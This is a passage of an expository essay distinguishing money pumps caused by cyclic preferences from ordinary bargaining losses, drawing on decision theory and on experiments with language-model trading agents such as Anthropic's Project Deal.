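# Money pumps and ordinary bargaining losses in experiments with interacting agents

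## Trades, preferences and two ways of losing value

A party that trades with others can end up poorer than necessary for two largely unrelated reasons. The first is an ordinary bargaining loss, in which the other side bargains better and gets a much more favorable price in a deal that is still worthwhile for both. The second is a money pump, in which the party's own choices are inconsistent, so someone can lead it through a series of trades, each of which it accepts willingly, and back to where it began with less money. Philosophers and decision theorists have argued about money pumps since the 1950s. Writers on both subjects use the word "exploitation", and this has become a practical problem now that researchers run experiments in which AI systems buy and sell on people's behalf.

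The agent is the person or software whose losses are in question. The counterpart is the party that trades with the agent. The principal is the person or firm for whom the agent trades, and who ultimately bears the losses.

### Preferences

In economics, preferring A to B roughly means choosing A when both are offered on the same terms. This definition doesn't depend on feelings, so it applies to computer programs as well as people. Buchanan and Foster (2026) applied it to twelve language models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They showed each model short menus of investments, with an expected return and a measure of risk for each investment, and required it to answer with a single label such as A or B. The model's preference is the pattern of its answers over many menus.

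Preferences are transitive when anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Cyclic preferences break this rule, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher rank when the ranks are adjacent, because it costs only $500 in salary, but prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. Each preference has a reason behind it, yet the academic has no favourite contract, because for each one there is another they would rather have.

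### What a buyer and a seller have to divide

A preference between a good and a sum of money implies a price limit. A buyer's reservation value is the most it would pay, and a seller's is the least it would take. Each side's alternatives usually set these limits. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) give the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer could get on the open market for $2.00 and the seller could sell there for $1.00. Neither has any reason to accept a worse price from the other, and both do better trading together at any price in between. Negotiators call that range the zone of possible agreement. Its width, here $1.00, is the surplus, which is the value that the trade creates and the price divides between the two sides. If the buyer's limit is below the seller's, there is no such range, and the sensible outcome is no deal.

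If *b* is the buyer's reservation value, *s* the seller's and *p* the price, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. The two gains add up to *b* − *s* whatever the price, so within the range from *s* to *b*, every extra dollar for one side is a dollar less for the other. A buyer who pays more than *b*, or a seller who takes less than *s*, has made a below-reservation trade and would have been better off not trading.

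In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) score these outcomes separately. For deals inside the range, they compute each side's share of the surplus. The buyer's share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*). They count deals outside the range in a violation rate. An agent can do badly on one measure and perfectly well on the other. For example, a buyer that never exceeds its limit may still pay close to that limit every time.

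### A language model that trades for someone

In most recent experiments the agent is a large language model, a program that produces text a fragment at a time, equipped with a system prompt and a channel for negotiating. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation begins. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the core of the buyer's prompt names the product, its features and its retail price, states a budget, and tells the model to seek the lowest possible price within that budget and reject anything above it. It also advises the model not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The agent uses the channel to exchange messages and offers with its counterpart, often a second language model with the opposite instructions.

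In the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, each agent starts its turn by writing out reasoning that the counterpart cannot see. It then issues up to three commands, chosen from making an offer at a stated price, accepting or rejecting the last offer, sending a message, looking up past market prices, waiting, and quitting. Offers are separate from messages, so a price mentioned in a message is not binding. The negotiation ends when one side accepts or quits, or after ten rounds. The experimenters drew both reservation values at random and wrote each into the prompt of the side it belonged to. Values assigned by an experimenter are called induced values. Because the experimenters know both sides' limits, they can compute exactly how much each party gained.

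Outside the laboratory, no experimenter assigns traders the values they place on goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let agents trade their belongings. The company's model, Claude, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. The answers went into a custom system prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled in the office chat system and made deals without human approval. In the run whose results counted, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

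Buchanan and Foster point out that a principal cannot specify in advance her preferences for every decision an agent will meet, so the model's default pattern of choosing fills the gaps in her prompt. If that pattern were cyclic, a counterpart could use it to take the principal's money. They argue that skill at reasoning would not rule this out, because answering factual questions correctly is different from choosing consistently between competing ends. In their own tests, the models ranked investments with few or no cycles, although moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it.

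### A sale at $55 and three swaps at $1

Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a second-hand printer and a buyer would pay up to $60, so the surplus is $20. They settle on $55, which gives the seller a gain of $15 and the buyer a gain of $5. An even split of the surplus, at a price of $50, is one of several baselines an experimenter might choose. Against that baseline, the buyer has a bargaining loss of $5. It has not violated its own preferences, because it would rather have the printer than the $55.

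Now suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. The agent starts with A. A counterpart who holds B and C offers it three swaps in turn.

| Swap | The agent gives | The agent gets | Preference behind the choice | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | C over A | $1 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | B over C | $2 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | A over B | $3 |

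The agent ends with the item it started with and is $3 poorer, though it never accepted a swap it disliked. The trades form a closed loop because the same goods are back in the same hands. They are also a money pump because the agent prefers A to A with $3 less, and it could have kept A for free. Gustafsson's version uses the three contracts. A dean charges the academic $20 for each change, and after three changes the academic is back on the original offer and has lost $60. Gustafsson traces the example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey.

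*Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, an online essay, notes that the usual argument assumes the agent prefers A not just to B, but to B plus a dollar. If a dollar is too much, the counterpart has to find a smaller charge that the agent will still pay. The $1 example also doesn't specify whether the agent knew what offers were coming, which a formal test for a money pump has to settle.

The sale creates $20 of value, and the buyer's complaint is that its share was too small. In the swaps, the second agent pays $3 and the goods end up where they started, so no value is created. However badly the buyer haggles, it cannot miss out on more than the $20 surplus in that sale unless it makes a below-reservation trade. The loop has no such limit because it can be repeated. Ten circuits would cost the second agent $30, provided that its preferences stay the same and it never notices what is happening.

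### What "exploited" might mean

When an experiment reports that an agent "was exploited" or "lost money", then, which of these happened, or was it something else?

A paper's wording is often a poor guide to which kind of loss occurred. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) ran three bargaining games, including a sale with the same values as the printer example (40 for the seller and 60 for the buyer, in an invented currency). Some models regularly earned more than others and, according to the introduction, the stronger ones "systematically exploit weaker counterparts". The only evidence for this is the unequal payoffs. Each game ended with the first accepted deal, so no agent could go through a cycle of trades, and a money pump cannot explain the difference.

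Zhu and colleagues use the phrase "financial loss" for two different outcomes. The first is a bargaining loss. When buying from a strong model, a weaker model paid roughly 2% more than a strong buyer did, and their table records the difference as overpaying. They also counted the deals in which a buyer agent went over its budget. The rate was nearly 12% for the worst model they tested, a small one called Qwen2.5-7B. If the budget is the most that the principal would pay, those are below-reservation trades. Such a trade can leave the same loss in the accounts as a money pump. Had the buyer in the printer example paid $63, it would have been $3 worse off than with no deal, the same amount that the three swaps cost. But it would have lost the $3 in a single trade against its own valuation, not through a cycle of trades.

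Three further causes can leave an agent with a disappointing balance:

- Persuasion works on what the agent believes, as when a seller agent in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, whose true limit was $1.29, offered $1.95 to an uninformed buyer as a "fair price".
- Poor instructions leave the agent to guess at what its principal wants, which is probably how one of Anthropic's volunteers came to own a second copy of a snowboard he already had.
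- Random variation enters because a language model normally draws each fragment of text from a probability distribution, so the same agent with the same prompt may settle at $52 in one run and $56 in the next.

These causes can also act together, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single price which ones were involved. Anthropic's agents sold the same broken folding bike in two parallel runs of the market, with the same seller and buyer. The larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $65 for it, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got $38. The $27 difference looks like a bargaining loss, since the larger model sold the same goods for more on average, but some of the difference for this bike may be luck. If the owner would privately have refused $38, the sale at that price was a below-reservation trade.

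The two kinds of loss have different remedies. Bergemann and colleagues found that the agents with the largest shares of the surplus opened with aggressive offers, conceded in measured steps and negotiated for longer. Tactics like these might bring the printer down from $55 to $48, but in the three swaps they could only lower the fee. An agent that haggles each swap from $1 down to 50 cents still finishes with A and is $1.50 poorer, and the counterpart can begin again. An agent that thought several trades ahead might turn down the first swap, and theorists have written a good deal about this, but planning ahead is a different skill from getting a good price. Changing the agent's preferences removes the weakness itself. If the agent comes to prefer A to C, it has no reason to give up A. The same change would not help the buyer who paid $55, because that buyer's preferences were not cyclic.

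## What a money pump is and what proves one

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with something it ranks below what it started with, even though it accepted each trade based on its own preferences. In the standard example, an agent pays a total of $3 to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, so it ends up with A again and $3 less. The ranking has to be the agent's own, so a trade that looks foolish to an outsider isn't part of a pump if the agent likes the result. Theft doesn't count either, because the victim hasn't accepted anything.

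Other definitions are narrower. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) defines the victim of a pump as a decision maker that pays a fee and returns to an earlier position, facing the same choices as before. If it chooses the same way again, it pays again. Gustafsson wants to show that certain preferences are irrational, so his definition is more demanding. His agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing every offer in advance. The payment can be any change for the worse in something the agent cares about, not only a loss of money.

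An experimenter usually only wants to tell from a record of trades whether an agent's choices are consistent, and there is a short test for that.

### The closed-loop test

An agent's position consists of the goods it holds and the money it has. Call its starting position 0, its position after the first trade 1, and so on up to position *n*. The trades form a closed loop if positions 0 and *n* contain the same goods. Now suppose four things about the agent:

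1. Its preferences between positions stay fixed from the first trade to the last.
2. Its preferences are transitive, including ties. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. With the same goods, it prefers more money to less.
4. It accepts a trade only if it likes the new position at least as much as the old one.

Such an agent can't finish a closed loop with less money than it had at the start. By condition 4, each position in the loop is at least as good as the one before it, so by condition 2, position *n* is at least as good as position 0. If the loop had cost the agent money, position 0 would contain the same goods as position *n* and more money, and by condition 3 the agent would strictly prefer position 0, which contradicts the previous step.

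The proof works for any finite number of trades, but not for an endless series. Gustafsson describes a trader who keeps offering the agent a little more money forever, but takes it all back, plus an extra charge, if the agent accepts every offer. Each trade is an improvement, but accepting all of them leaves the agent poorer. Real experiments have a finite number of trades, so this exception is mainly of interest to philosophers.

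### The same test in dollars

If the agent puts a fixed money value *u* on everything it might hold, the test becomes a matter of addition. The agent's gain from one trade is

*u*(received) − *u*(given) − price,

where the price is negative if the agent is the one who gets paid. In a closed loop, whatever the agent receives in one trade it gives up in a later one. Each value therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the values cancel. What remains is minus the net payment. If the agent has paid $3 on balance, its gains add up to −$3, so at least one of them is negative. That trade is a below-reservation trade.

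Suppose, for example, that A is worth $10 to the agent, B $12 and C $14.

| Swap | Value received | Value given | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | $14 | $10 | $1 | $3 |
| C for B | $12 | $14 | $1 | −$3 |
| B for A | $10 | $12 | $1 | −$3 |
| Whole loop | $36 | $36 | $3 | −$3 |

Other values would put the loss in other rows, but the total would still be −$3, so at least one of the three swaps must lose $1 or more. If goods affect each other's value, as left and right shoes do, *u* has to apply to everything the agent holds rather than to single items.

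The experimenter can show that an agent's trades are inconsistent without knowing *u*. If an agent buys a printer for $58 and sells it back for $50, no fixed value can justify both trades, because the purchase requires a value of at least $58 and the sale a value of at most $50. To tell which trade was the mistake, the experimenter needs an independent value, such as one induced in the prompt. If the induced value was $60, the sale was the mistake, and if it was $45, the purchase was.

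No single set of values fits all the choices of an agent with cyclic preferences. The agent likes each swap when it makes it, and a trade appears to fall below its reservation value only when someone tries to fit one set of values to all its choices. If the agent's principal has fixed values, though, at least one of the swaps was a bad trade for the principal.

### Why poor bargaining cannot produce a losing loop

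An agent that values a printer at $60 and respects that limit pays at most $60 for it. Once it owns the printer, it won't sell for less than $60. In the worst case it buys and sells at $60 and breaks even. Every trade within the agent's limits has a gain of zero or more, so a series of such trades can't add up to a loss.

A skilled trader might have bought the same printer for $42 and sold it to someone else for $75, a profit of $33. Compared with that trader, the agent that broke even has a bargaining loss of $33, but it has as much money as it started with. Bad bargaining over a closed loop therefore means missing out on profit, so if the agent's balance falls, something other than bargaining skill has gone wrong.

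### What a losing loop leaves open

A losing loop proves that no fixed, transitive preferences that favor more money are consistent with all the agent's acceptances, but it doesn't identify the cause. Cyclic preferences break condition 2, but an error, such as misreading $58 as $48, breaks condition 4 and costs just as much. A counterpart might also change the agent's valuation by praising the printer before selling it and criticizing it before buying it back. Or circumstances may change on their own, as when the agent's principal moves to an office that already has a printer, which makes selling at $50 sensible.

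Some series of trades only look like closed loops. Someone who buys a printer for $55, uses it for a month and sells it for $50 has paid $5 for a month of printing. A commenter in the online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* points out that a rational agent could pay for benefits an outsider can't easily see, and its trades would look exactly like a money pump. An experimenter can reduce the risk of this mistake by using tokens or assigned values, which leave fewer hidden benefits to pay for.

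Transitivity can also fail without a full cycle of strict preferences. Suppose an agent prefers C to A by more than a dollar, but is indifferent between A and B and between B and C. It pays $1 to swap A for C, then swaps C for B and B for A at no charge, and is back at A with $1 less. But because the agent is indifferent, it might equally well have refused the free swaps. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic argument therefore covers only cycles of strict preference and does not defend transitivity in general. The online essay *Money pumping* similarly links immunity from the strongest kind of pump with transitivity of strict preference only.

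Gustafsson extends the argument to ties by replacing the three items with three lottery tickets.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | A | B | C |
| Ticket 2 | B | C | A |
| Ticket 3 | C | A | B |

Ticket 1 is as good as ticket 2 in draws 1 and 2 and better in draw 3, where ticket 1 pays C and ticket 2 pays A. By the same reasoning, ticket 2 is better than ticket 3, and ticket 3 is better than ticket 1. The agent's strict preferences now form a cycle, so a trader can charge for every swap. This step relies on the principle that a ticket that is never worse than another and sometimes better is the better ticket, a dominance principle most people would find hard to reject.

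### Money pumped from purchase data

Shoppers rarely trade in circles, but their receipts can contain the same kind of inconsistency. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, imagine a trader who knows what a consumer will buy over a number of rounds. In each round *t*, the trader sells the consumer the bundle of goods *x*(*t*) that the consumer wants, at the market prices *p*(*t*). The trader buys the same bundles on the market at the same prices, but in a cheaper order. If *s*(*t*) is the round whose bundle the trader buys in round *t*, the trader's profit is

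*MP* = Σ *p*(*t*) · [*x*(*t*) − *x*(*s*(*t*))],

where the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up the results. Over all the rounds the trader buys exactly what it sells, so its stock ends up unchanged. The data contain a money pump if any order gives a positive profit, and the profit from the best order is the total money pump.

Their simplest example has two goods and two rounds.

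| Round | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 and $2 | 1 and 2 units | $5 | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | $2 and $1 | 2 and 1 units | $5 | $4 | $1 |

The consumer buys more of whichever good is more expensive. In each of two rounds, the trader sells one bundle for $5 and buys the other for $4, making $2 in total.

Here the trader's stock, rather than the consumer's, returns to where it started. The consumer ends up with both bundles and has paid $10 for goods that would have cost $8 in the other order. The closed-loop test still applies, because each purchase implies a limit on what the consumer would pay for a swap. By paying $5 for the first bundle when the second cost $4, the consumer shows that the first is worth at least $1 more to it. The second round implies that the second bundle is worth at least $1 more than the first,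 and no fixed money values can satisfy both.

Lanier and colleagues show that this holds in general. The total money pump is zero exactly when some fixed set of money values makes every purchase the best available after subtracting its price. Economists call such a consumer quasilinear. When no set of values fits, the total money pump equals the least value the consumer must have wasted, whichever values one assumes. Part of their proof uses the same cancellation as the closed-loop test. When someone sells and buys the same collection of bundles, the bundles' values cancel and only the prices remain.

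A positive figure doesn't show that the consumer's preferences are at fault. Lanier and colleagues also consider a consumer who has perfectly consistent values but acts on out-of-date prices. This consumer's purchases can still contain a pump, and with enough data Lanier and colleagues can recover the true values behind them. For an AI agent that buys from a price list it looked up yesterday, out-of-date prices seem at least as likely an explanation as cyclic preferences.

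### A pump on a consumer who maximises utility

A trader can also extract money from purchases that economists would ordinarily regard as rational. For example, a household might spend $1 on candles in November and $6 in December, because of the holidays. A box costs $1 in November and $2 in December, so the household buys one box and then three. Its preferences are ordinary, since it wants as many candles as it can get for the money it has set aside each month.

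A trader can still make $2. In November it buys three boxes for $3 and sells one to the household for $1, a loss of $2 for the month. In December it buys one more box for $2 and sells the household three for $6, a gain of $4. The household could have kept the $2 by stocking up in November.

Fixed money values can't explain these purchases. In November the household declined two extra boxes at $1 each, so the two together were worth at most $2 to it. In December it bought two extra boxes at $2 each, so they were worth at least $4. The difference is again $2. But ordinary consumer theory requires only that each purchase was the best the household could do with the money it spent that month, not that the household had fixed money values.

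A constrained pump reflects this distinction by adding a rule that the trader may not lose money in any round. The candle scheme breaks this rule because the trader has to be $2 down in November. In the two-good example, the trader makes $1 in each round, so it qualifies.

The rule matches the standard test of consistency in economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a consumer bought one bundle when another cost no more, economists treat the purchase as evidence that the first is at least as good. If the other bundle was strictly cheaper, they treat the first as strictly better, because they assume the consumer could have used the spare money for something. Purchases violate GARP if a chain of these comparisons implies that one bundle is at least as good as a second, but another purchase implies that the second is strictly better.

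Suppose a trader sells a consumer bundle 1 and buys bundle 2 in the first round, sells bundle 2 and buys bundle 3 in the next, and continues until it buys back bundle 1. If the trader never loses money in a round, the bundle the consumer buys always costs at least as much as the one the trader buys. By the reasoning above, bundle 1 is at least as good as bundle 2, bundle 2 at least as good as bundle 3, and so on back to bundle 1. If the trader makes a profit overall, at least one of these comparisons is strict, so the chain violates GARP. Conversely, any violation of GARP gives the trader a cycle of bundles on which it makes money without ever being behind.

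The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there is a utility function under which each purchase was the best the consumer could afford. The household with the candles satisfies GARP, but the consumer in the two-good example doesn't, because in each round it could have bought the other bundle and had $1 left.

The right version depends on what happens to money the buyer doesn't spend. A purchasing agent that works for a firm returns it, so the firm loses $2 on the candles whether or not the purchases violate GARP, and the unconstrained figure is the relevant one. For a household with a separate budget each month, GARP is the fairer test. Lanier and colleagues note that earlier indexes of the money that could be pumped from shopping data counted only GARP violations, so their own total is never smaller than those figures. Both kinds of figure are hypothetical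 arbitrage profits, because nobody made the trades.

### An agent that sees the offers coming

Philosophers use money pumps to argue that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited, and that an agent who can be exploited is irrational. Mongin says that critics have disputed both steps. The most common objection to the first is that an agent with foresight would refuse the trades.

If the agent offered the three $1 swaps knows that all three are coming and that they will stop as soon as it refuses one, it can reason backwards from the last. If it held B, it would pay $1 for A. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave it with A and $3 poorer. It would rather keep C, so it would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A and paying $1 for C. It prefers C, so it accepts the first offer and refuses the second. It has not been pumped, because it paid $1 for something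 it wanted and still has it.

Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version, but it doesn't defeat every version. In what he calls the Upfront Money Pump, the agent holds A and the trader begins by asking for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A at no charge, and if the agent refuses that too, the trader offers C for A. The agent again reasons from the last offer to the first.

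| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | It gets C | It keeps A | Accept, since it prefers C to A |
| Second | It gets B | It goes on to get C | Accept, since it prefers B to C |
| First | It keeps A and pays $1 | It goes on to get B | Accept, since it prefers A to B, even at $1 |

So the agent pays $1 to keep what it already had. If adding a penny to every option never changes its preferences, a longer series of offers can get it to pay more than $1,000,000.

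Rabinowicz found money pumps that work against agents with foresight in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), and added another in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001). Critics replied that backward induction relies on the strange assumption that an agent will trust itself to choose rationally later, even in situations it could reach only by choosing irrationally first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption by making every recommended choice end the game, as the $1 payment does above. *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the foresight objection with dominance reasoning instead.

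These replies seem to work as philosophical arguments, but they show a limit of the closed-loop test. The agent in the Upfront Money Pump doesn't prefer A with $1 less to A. It pays because it expects to end up with B otherwise, so condition 4 fails. An agent with consistent preferences might do something similar. For example, a shopkeeper who pays protection money ends up with the same shop and less money, but nobody would infer that her preferences are cyclic. An experimenter using the test therefore has to make sure that refusing an offer leaves the agent with what it has and brings no later penalty.

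### An agent that remembers or sticks to a plan

An agent can also base its choices on its past holdings or plans. It could refuse any trade that would return it to an earlier holding with less money, or it could stick to a plan to keep A whatever anyone offers. Philosophers call sticking to such a plan resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* traces the idea to McClennen, who described it in 1990 as a kind of cooperation between a person's present and future selves. The paper also raises the question of whether people are psychologically capable of it.

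Gustafsson rules out such agents by assuming what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still open to an agent should affect which of them it is rational to choose. In an online exchange with critics, he wrote that the fact that A could have been chosen earlier shouldn't matter later.

Gustafsson's book considers the ways of being resolute one by one. If the agent follows its plan while preferring to deviate, it acts against its own preference at the moment of choice, which he considers irrational. If it changes its preferences so that it no longer wants to deviate, it escapes the pump, but only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to discredit. The agent might also stick to its plan because it cares about not being pumped. Gustafsson compares this to caring about sunk costs, because once the agent has lost the chance to keep A for free,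 that lost chance is no reason to turn down a trade it would otherwise want.

The online essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* provisionally rejects the book's case, arguing that someone who thinks an agent should choose the best overall policy at the start and then follow it has no reason to accept separability. *Money Pump with Foresight* takes the intermediate position that a resolute chooser can't be exploited, but rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute.

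Whoever is right about rationality, a language model won't lose money in an experiment if it can see the earlier offers, recognises A when it is offered again and refuses to pay for it. Failing to pump an agent is therefore weak evidence that its preferences are consistent. *On money pumps* (2001) shows formally that behavior can meet none of the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. To test whether a model that avoids the pump still has cyclic preferences, an experimenter could present each pair of options in a separate conversation, so that the model has no history to consult.

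An agent that refuses every trade is safe from money pumps, but it also gives up whatever share of the $20 surplus it might have won in the printer sale.

### Payments that are too small to collect

Gustafsson assumes that an agent who strictly prefers one option to another would pay some amount, however small, to swap, so the trader can always charge something. Without that assumption, an agent could avoid the money pump by preferring never to pay for anything.

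*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* denies that there must be a payment small enough for the agent to accept. If a cent is too much, the trader could offer a lottery in which the agent pays $1 with some tiny probability. But a physical device, such as a series of coin flips, has to produce that probability, and some probabilities are too small for any device to produce. A reader replied that a cheap lottery ticket would do in practice, with the agent paying $1 if the ticket won. The author answered that the chance of paying would still be one in a billion, and a strange agent's preferences may be too weak for it to accept even that.

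The objection seems correct, but it has little bearing on whether the agent loses money. The essay concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between the three items. If the swaps were free, it would repeat the cycle any number of times and lose nothing. An experimenter could still detect its preferences by offering free swaps in the opposite direction. The cyclic agent would refuse them all, whereas an indifferent agent would have no reason to refuse in only one direction.

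### An agent that doesn't know what is coming

Gustafsson requires the agent to know the offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you do is no sign of irrationality. The four conditions of the closed-loop test don't require knowledge of future offers, so an agent that meets them can't lose money over a loop through ignorance alone. But ignorance can lead to a loss when the agent departs from condition 4 for a good reason.

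An agent that buys to resell can lose money even if its preferences are consistent. Suppose it values a printer at $60 but pays $65 because it expects a customer to offer $70 tomorrow. If the customer never appears and the best remaining offer is $62, it should sell and accept the $3 loss. The sale closes the loop and leaves the agent poorer, but the purchase was a reasonable bet.

Another case arises when the agent can't compare two things. In Gustafsson's example, someone has no preference between an apple and an orange but isn't indifferent either, since adding a few cents to one of them wouldn't make them prefer it. This person might swap the apple for the orange, and later pay ten cents to swap back. Neither trade goes against a preference, yet they end up with the same apple and ten cents less. Had they known about the second offer, they could have seen the risk and kept the apple.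 Gustafsson argues that such incomplete preferences are irrational too, but his argument needs further assumptions. He also concedes that the scheme isn't a reliable way to make money, because the person may keep the orange and never pay the ten cents.

The trader may need less foresight than these stories suggest. Lanier and colleagues consider a trader that can't predict any particular purchase and knows only how often each price and each bundle occurs. In the long run, it makes as much per round as a trader that knows the whole future. A trader that has only watched an agent for a while may therefore be able to exploit it. Whether the loss also counts against the agent's preferences is a separate question, which is easier to judge if experimenters give the agent the full list of offers before the first trade.

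## Losses from weaker negotiating skill

The simplest explanation for a bad price is that the counterpart negotiates better. Testing this requires changing the negotiator while keeping the goods, the people and their wishes the same. Anthropic came close to doing this in Project Deal, which used its employees' real belongings.

### The same belongings in four markets

In December 2025, Anthropic ran four copies of the office market at once. All 69 employees took part in each copy, with the same belongings, the same interview answers and $100 each to spend. In Runs A and D, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In Runs B and C, each employee had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only the deals in Run A counted. The employees learned this, and that the models differed, only after they had answered a survey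 about the results.

Models were assigned to employees at random, so employees with better belongings were no more likely to get the better agent. But prices depend mostly on the item, so a comparison of all Opus sales with all Haiku sales would still partly reflect which items each model sold, such as snowboards or ping-pong balls. Anthropic therefore compared prices for the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average (p = 0.011), meaning that a difference at least this large would have a 1.1% chance of occurring if the models were equally good.

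That comparison ignores which model was buying. A second analysis used all 782 deals from the four runs and estimated the effects of both sides together:

price = item + run + 2.68 × *S* − 2.45 × *B*

Here "item" is the usual price of that item and "run" is the general price level in that market. *S* is 1 if Opus is the seller and 0 if Haiku is, and *B* is the same for the buyer. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). Each effect is about a fifth of the median price, which was $12. Runs A and D can't be used to compare the models, since everyone had Opus, but their prices improve the estimate of what each item usually sells for.

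Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and only $18.63 from Opus buyers. This gap of $5.55 is more than twice the estimated buyer effect, but it is harder to interpret because the two averages cover whatever goods each pair of models happened to trade. Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive things, or Haiku may do especially badly against Opus, and the averages don't distinguish between these explanations. The equation doesn't capture the second possibility because it adds the buyer and seller effects separately.

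Part of Opus's advantage came from its asking prices. It listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer talked the price down to $35.

### Deals that only one model made

Anthropic randomly assigned the models but not the deals. An item has a price only if it sells, and the model affects who buys it. Anthropic warns that the estimates may overstate Opus's effect on prices if Opus agents found better opportunities.

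Suppose two colleagues want a lamp, one willing to pay up to $30 and the other up to $20. An agent that finds the first colleague might sell the lamp for $25, and an agent that finds the second might sell it for $18. The $7 difference would appear as a seller effect even if the two agents haggled equally well. The lamp's owner is $7 worse off, just as if the agent had haggled badly, but the remedy in this case would be a wider search for buyers.

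The price comparison excludes items that an agent fails to sell. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents (p = 0.001), so some of the loss from having Haiku probably comes from deals that never happened. An item was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was offering it, but this difference fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

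### What the employees noticed

The employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both close to the midpoint of 4. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378).

Anthropic also showed the employees what they would have bought and sold in each run and asked them to rank the four bundles. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. If each had chosen between the two by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345).

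Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but 28 people are too few to show it. If 60% of all users preferred what Opus got them, 17 out of 28 is about the expected result. The bundles also contained different things, and someone who got a bike in one run but not in the other was unlikely to rank the bundles by a difference of a few dollars. The fairness ratings fit ordinary bargaining losses, because a deal can be $3 worse than it might have been and still suit both people.

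Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. Employees who asked for hard bargaining in their interviews sold their items for roughly $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for that, the advantage shrank to about $1 (p = 0.275). Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale (p = 0.43) or on the price buyers paid, which was $0.56 higher for aggressive buyers (p = 0.778). This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models, since the employees chose their own instructions. Anthropic notes that the result is somewhat in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

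### Why a low price isn't evidence of a cycle

A seller whose lowest acceptable price for the broken folding bike is $30 can consistently sell it for $65 in one run and $38 in another. The seller prefers either sum to keeping the bike, and will take $38 if nobody offers more. By contrast, an agent that sold the bike for $38 and then bought it back for $65 would have the same bike and $27 less.

Anthropic compared prices, numbers of deals and survey answers. It never offered an agent a series of swaps leading back to its original goods, or tested whether an agent's preferences between items formed a cycle. Haiku's lower selling prices are compatible with perfectly consistent preferences, and Haiku might even be the more consistent of the two models. Random assignment supports the claim that the model caused the price difference, but it doesn't show which weakness in the model was responsible.

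Opus sold goods for more and bought them for less, which suggests that it negotiated better, if negotiating includes choosing an asking price and finding the right counterpart. An agent that simply overvalued goods would also hold out for more as a seller, but it would pay more as a buyer.

### A second snowboard

The employee who got a second copy of his own snowboard did so in Run A, where every agent was Opus, so the weaker model didn't cause that outcome.

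This loss is hard to classify. Suppose the agent paid $80 for the board, reasonably believing it was worth $120 to a keen snowboarder. By the agent's valuation, the purchase gained $40. But if the principal already owned the same board and a second was worth only $20 to him, he lost $60. The trade was below-reservation given his actual wishes, even though it was good given the agent's understanding of them. Haggling the price down to $50 would still have left him with a $30 loss.

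It wasn't a money pump either, since the agent made a single purchase. If the owner sold the spare board for $60 the next day, he would have bought at $80 and sold at $60, which is a losing closed loop. But the loss would arise because his agent had misread what he wanted, and his own preferences could be consistent throughout. Either the board never came up in the interview, or it did and the agent ignored it. Anthropic says only that the interviews didn't always elicit much detail.

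Another agent spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself. The employee had told the agent it could buy itself something for less than $5, though to an outsider this probably looks like the stranger purchase.

### Unequal prices and broken limits

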